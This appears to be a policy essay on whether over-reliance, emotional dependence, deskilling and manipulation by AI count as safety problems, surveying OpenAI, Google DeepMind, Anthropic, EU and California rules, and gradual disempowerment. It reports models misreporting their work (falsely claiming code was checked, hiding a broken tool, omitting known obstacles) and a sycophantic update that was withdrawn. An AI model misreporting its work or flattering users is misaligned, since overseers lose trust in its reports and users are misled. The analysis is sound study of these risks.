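Critics also worry about misuse, because an accurate simulation of how AI influences people could teach someone how to influence them. Supporters answer that an unscrupulous company could already learn this from its own users, so simulations would mainly help outside evaluators, who have no such users to study. This is a good answer about large AI companies, but it is less reassuring about a small group of propagandists, who also lack users and could benefit from simulations for the same reason.

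### Losing influence step by step

Over-reliance on AI may also contribute to a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites an overview that lists it as one of three broad pathways to existential or catastrophic risk, along with misalignment and a single point of failure.

One way this could happen is gradual disempowerment, an idea Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. As Saeri and colleagues summarise the argument in the Delphi study, economies, governments and cultures have always needed people's labour, thinking and consent, and this has given ordinary people some power over them. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. As AI takes over what people contribute, these checks may weaken. Gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence over society, whereas Sharma and colleagues looked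 for conversations that could disempower a single user.

Over-reliance on AI systems could contribute to people losing influence over how society runs. In an invented example, a city starts using an AI system to plan its bus routes, and at first its planners check every proposal. The proposals are good, so the planners check less, and the city stops replacing those who retire. Years later, residents object to a new plan and suggest another. Nobody at the city council can judge whether the residents' plan would work, so the council asks the AI system. The council can still legally reject the system's advice, but it has no practical way to decide when it should. If the same thing happened in tax offices, courts and banks, people could lose much of their influence, even though each step had seemed reasonable.

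Some of the Delphi experts had similar fears. One expected people to depend so heavily on large numbers of interacting AI agents that they could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong. Another, who cited gradual disempowerment, put the chance of catastrophe from loss of human agency at 10% without new measures and 5% with pragmatic ones.

Over-reliance is only part of this argument. Even planners who checked every route could lose their jobs if AI did the work more cheaply. Saeri and colleagues conclude that such changes call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections, because technical safeguards on a model can't prevent them. No one has shown that the whole sequence is likely. But if it is plausible, people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to study dependence in institutions, though less reason to study whether a chatbot takes someone's side in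 a quarrel with a sister.

### Neglect, priority and the boundaries of a field

The small number of papers on deskilling and addiction doesn't show that they should be a priority, since some subjects deserve few papers. Neglect still matters, because the first researchers on a problem can often make easier discoveries than later ones. In a simple model, the benefit of adding one researcher is *kS*/*n*, where *S* is the size of the problem, *n* is the number of people already working on it, and *k* measures how readily research can reduce it.

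Suppose 1,000 people work on catastrophic risk and 10 on over-reliance, and research is equally good at reducing both (*k* is the same). One more researcher would then do more good on over-reliance unless catastrophic risk is more than 100 times as large a problem. Someone who gives great weight to future generations may well think it is. Someone who thinks it is only 20 times as large should still send the next researcher to over-reliance. The counts of papers provide evidence only about *n*. The Delphi study provides evidence about *S* but little about *k*, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work.

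Expert rankings can't determine what belongs to AI safety either. The Delphi experts estimated that, with pragmatic measures in place, the chance of catastrophe would be 12% for environmental harm, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for misalignment. If the field were defined by severity, environmental harm would belong in it more than misalignment would, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* left environmental impact out of its scope. A risk may also rank low because safety work has succeeded. Air crashes would rank low among likely causes of death, but preventing them is still the main purpose of aviation safety.

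## What developers and governments already treat as safety

Companies and governments have to make decisions about AI safety without an agreed definition of it. Developers decide which tests to run before releasing a model and which results would stop the release, and legislators decide which products to forbid. These decisions show which effects on users they treat as a safety matter, and how seriously. Testing for a harm and publishing the score is a much weaker commitment than holding a model back until the harm is under control.

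### OpenAI's two sets of safety rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the gravest risks and ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower on each one with safeguards in place. GPT-4o received a borderline "medium" for persuasion, so OpenAI would have had to hold back a much more persuasive model.

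In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it tracks. It said it would address the risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has not restored persuasion to the list, although experiments have since found that AI can out-persuade trained debaters.

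OpenAI also runs standard tests on each new model. These already covered suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis. It counts reliance as a concern when someone shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

An automated grader found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The two results aren't directly comparable because they use different older models. The 97% score measures how closely the model followed OpenAI's definition of a good reply. Some clinicians might dispute that definition, since they agreed with one another only 71% to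 77% of the time across the mental health topics.

In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model replies that it is there to add to what people offer, not replace it, and that the user deserves connection with others. It also says it is always available and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A clinician might consider this a kind way to keep a lonely person talking about the problem, or might object that it gives them another reason to stay in the chat. The test grades the reply but doesn't check whether the user later called a friend.

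The tests have since become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model and adapt to what it writes. OpenAI designed these to find problems that emerge only over many exchanges. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so even a model with a high score can violate them often. If 98% of messages complied, a conversation containing 50 of them would still include one violation on average.

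### Facts, skills and honest reports

OpenAI also tests how often its models get facts wrong, but these tests provide little evidence about over-reliance. One uses conversations in which users flagged a factual error in an earlier model's reply. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer errors in these conversations and is less likely to repeat the flagged one. This is useful evidence of reliability, but users don't flag the errors they accept, which are the ones relevant to over-reliance.

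The health tests have a similar limit. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on a test of answers for clinicians, up from 60.5 for its predecessor. The test grades only the answers, but how people used a model's answers made a large difference in the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues. The card's sections on model safety, health and factual errors include no test of whether people lose skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same gap in developers' documents up to 2025.

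OpenAI does treat users' false beliefs about what the AI itself has done as a central safety problem. The section on alignment describes tests of whether a model falsely reports that it has finished or checked code, and whether it discloses that its search tool is broken. OpenAI is concerned because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, and because such deception may indicate that the model puts finishing a task ahead of safety. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the broken search tool ten times as often.

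This supports the view that alignment already covers some of what users believe, but that coverage can be narrow. It includes a programmer who wrongly believes the AI ran a test, but not one who is right about that and can no longer write a test. A setback in this area also did not stop a release. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, and released them with that finding in the summary.

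### Outside tests of the same products

In August 2026, the independent evaluator Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which helped make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled in less clear cases, such as when a user asked for a story or role-play about suicide. The improvement that OpenAI reports is therefore probably not just a result of grading its own models, at least in clear emergencies.

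A second outside test was more critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental alerts about dangerous chats and less "friend"-like behaviour. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, is based on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But no parental alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's.

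In its September card, OpenAI had reported improvement in all six of its categories for under-18s, including emotional reliance. Both reports can be right, because OpenAI compared the new model's replies with the old model's, whereas the institute assessed whether the whole product, including its alerts, was good enough for children. The standard in safety science is acceptable risk, and a product can improve in every category and still be too risky to meet it.

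### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which resembles OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm. The company must review the safety case for such a model and find it adequate before making the model generally available.

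The threshold is high and concerns misuse. A campaign that used a model to persuade thousands of people not to evacuate before a hurricane might reach it. A chatbot that took each user's side in a family quarrel would not, because nobody is misusing it and no single quarrel is severe.

Anthropic has written more than either company about ordinary reliance. In the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide Claude's training, Anthropic says it wants Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, offer balanced perspectives, and avoid encouraging dependence that isn't in a person's interest. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but that changes if they have said they want to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it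 while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

This is close to what Gabriel called aligning with informed preferences, but Claude would often have to guess what those preferences are, as with the manager who never asked to learn. Claude also may not do what Anthropic wants in practice. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before the constitution appeared, so their findings can't show whether it helped.

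In this document, Anthropic defines "broadly safe" narrowly, as not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and gives this priority over Claude's other values. It places users' independent thinking under honesty and ethics. The company with the fullest written treatment of dependence therefore doesn't classify it as a safety issue, and evidently didn't need to do so to train a model with it in mind.

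### Laws and official reports

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, whether or not that was the objective, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

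A companion app that made lonely users feel guilty until they spent their savings would probably break this law. The chatbot that mistook a haemorrhage for a migraine would not, because a mistake isn't a manipulative technique. It is less clear whether the law covers sycophancy, which can distort someone's decisions and harm them. If the sycophancy arose by accident in training, a company could argue that it wasn't purposeful.

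The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers of the most capable models comply with another part of the AI Act. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list of risks three months earlier. Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

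A California law in force since January 2026 regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators may not let these chatbots talk to users without a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default tell them at least every three hours to take a break and remind them that they are not talking to a human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't require operators to find out whether users have become dependent on the chatbot.

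Britain's AI Safety Institute narrowed its public remit when it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still continued to study users' beliefs, and several researchers behind the large persuasion experiments of 2025 worked there. It tests models with the companies' cooperation and has no power to stop a release.

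International reviews by scientists take a broader view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places influence and manipulation under malicious use, reliability under malfunctions, and human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market. The section on autonomy covers early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust its output without enough scrutiny, and signs of greater loneliness among a small share of people who use companion apps. The report makes no policy recommendations, including on how developers should respond to these risks.

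*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists "mental health and consumer protection" as a separate policy area, alongside biological security and loss of control. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, helped produce this research agenda in July 2026. It calls for ways to measure and prevent sycophancy, quick screening for unknown risks before release, monitoring to identify vulnerable users, and clear procedures for reporting incidents. It also calls for real-world trials of effects on mental health, with a cautious, graduated rollout like that of a new drug. Its priorities for this area do not include loss of skill.

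### Hard stops and softer measures

The 2026 essay *The other half of AI safety* complains that catastrophic risks get hard stops while harm to users gets softer measures. The table shows what each document covers and whether it gives anyone the power to delay or block a release.

| Body and document | Manipulation | Emotional reliance | Over-reliance on facts | Deskilling | Can it delay or block a release? |
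|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not since 2025 | No | No | No | Yes, for the risks it tracks |
| OpenAI, standard safety tests | Only deception about the AI's own work | Yes | Tests errors, not reliance | No | Possibly, but with no published threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, if severe | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes, as respect for independent thinking | Partly | No, it guides training |
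| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, if significantly harmful | Only if a system exploits it | No | No | Yes, by law |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if large-scale or aimed at key decision-makers | No | No | No | Yes, for signatories |
| California companion chatbot law | No | Partly | No | No | Yes, if there is no suicide protocol |
| UK AI Security Institute | Studies it | Studies it | Not a focus | Not a focus | No |
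| Bengio and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus | Partly, through sycophancy | Partly, through mental health | No specific priority | No specific priority | No, but it proposes a gradual rollout |

The complaint is wrong about manipulation, which can block a release under Google DeepMind's framework, the EU code and Article 5. It is largely right about the other three columns. The documents that discuss over-reliance on AI for facts or loss of skill can't block a release, and those that can block one either omit these problems or cover them only indirectly. Emotional reliance is partly covered, because California can stop a companion chatbot from operating if it lacks a suicide protocol, but not for making people dependent.

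OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company encrypted copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply. The model's card does not describe a similar pause because a model encouraged attachment.

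But OpenAI lifted the stop and released the model once it judged its safeguards sufficient. Its two November models also met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and one was the first it had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Under these frameworks, the company therefore sets the conditions for lifting a hard stop and decides whether it has met them. Models below the threshold can also face limits. When GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the Critical level in June, OpenAI still chose a phased release because its tests could not capture every way that people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

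Companies have also withdrawn or restricted products because of harm to users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said afterwards that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the release, but that it had gone ahead because its measurements and trial users' reactions looked good. It promised to consider blocking future launches over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when it could not measure these well. It also said that people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice would become a larger part of its safety work. Later that year, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to hold open-ended conversations with its companion chatbots.

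These cases weaken the complaint, since companies evidently can use hard stops to protect users. They also support part of it, because both stops came after the product had reached the public and neither followed a threshold that outsiders could check. OpenAI might have blocked models under its promise since then without anyone outside the company knowing. In the Astra card, OpenAI mentions a "safety bar" for its tests of model behaviour but doesn't give the score needed to clear it.

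### The companies' answer

OpenAI says it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Slow loss of skill clearly doesn't qualify, because the harm isn't immediate and people can usually retrain.

The conditions make sense for deciding when to stop before any harm has occurred. But the severity condition excludes less than it seems to, because rare harms from a very widely used product can add up to the same total as a single disaster. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a chatbot that contributed to the death of one user in 400,000 would contribute to 3,000 deaths. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the framework does not seem to have been written with adding up rare individual harms in mind.

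Adding up OpenAI's three estimates of how many weekly users show signs of distress or heightened attachment also overstates the scale, because the groups overlap. The sum is 0.37%, or nearly 3 million people at the time, but the total would be 1.2 million if the groups overlapped completely.

A hard stop could also hurt people. OpenAI thinks ChatGPT can offer a supportive space to people in distress and guide them towards friends, family or professionals. A chatbot that ended every conversation about loneliness could not be accused of encouraging attachment, but it would leave people who have nobody else to talk to without support. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent does no comparable harm. The harm from ending conversations about loneliness is a good reason to prefer better replies to refusals, but it doesn't justify releasing a model whose replies are worse than its predecessor's.

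Stronger intervention can also invade people's privacy. When OpenAI detected users who were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers, who could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect the privacy of people's conversations with ChatGPT. An opponent of paternalism would probably also involve the police only when a user threatens other people.

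The most practical difficulty is measurement. Before release, a tester can ask a model for an exploit and see whether it works, but dependence develops in people after release, so no test of the model alone can establish how much there will be. This explains why a company might not set a threshold in advance, but with a gradual rollout it could measure dependence among early users before releasing the model more widely.

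Suppose a company gives an update to a random 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users (12 million people) and compares them with another 12 million who keep the old version. If 18,000 people (0.15%) in the second group show signs of heightened attachment in a week, an update that raised the rate by a tenth would produce 19,800 in the first. If each person's result is independent, chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 200, so a difference of 1,800 would be easy to detect. The company could decide beforehand to halt the rollout if the rate rose by that much.

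Such a rule would require a company to halt a release over harm to users, and it would rely on the phased releases that companies already use for other reasons. But if the update changed how people write, an error in the detection system could create a false difference, and signs of attachment are not proof of harm. The first 12 million people would also bear the risk. To detect deskilling, the rollout would have to last months or years, longer than most models stay current.

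### What current practice can tell us

These documents are good evidence that companies can work on emotional reliance. OpenAI has defined it, built tests for it and reported that successive models do better on those tests, so it is hard to argue that the subject is too vague for safety engineers to handle. There is no such evidence that companies can do the same for deskilling.

These measures are also evidence of what companies and governments have reason to do. OpenAI expanded its tests after reports of delusions and suicides, and two months after a lawsuit over a teenager's death. California's legislators acted amid the same publicity. A death that leaves a grieving family and a chat log is much more likely to lead to a rule than a slight decline in how well a million people check what they read, regardless of which does more harm in total.

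Neither kind of evidence shows what the field ought to cover. If official lists determined the scope of AI safety, persuasion would have stopped being a safety problem at OpenAI in April 2025 and become one at Google DeepMind that September, though the models' effect on people's opinions was the same whether or not persuasion was listed. A law also has to define an offence that a court can recognise, which is partly why Article 5 requires significant harm, but researchers do not have to prove a case before deciding what to study.
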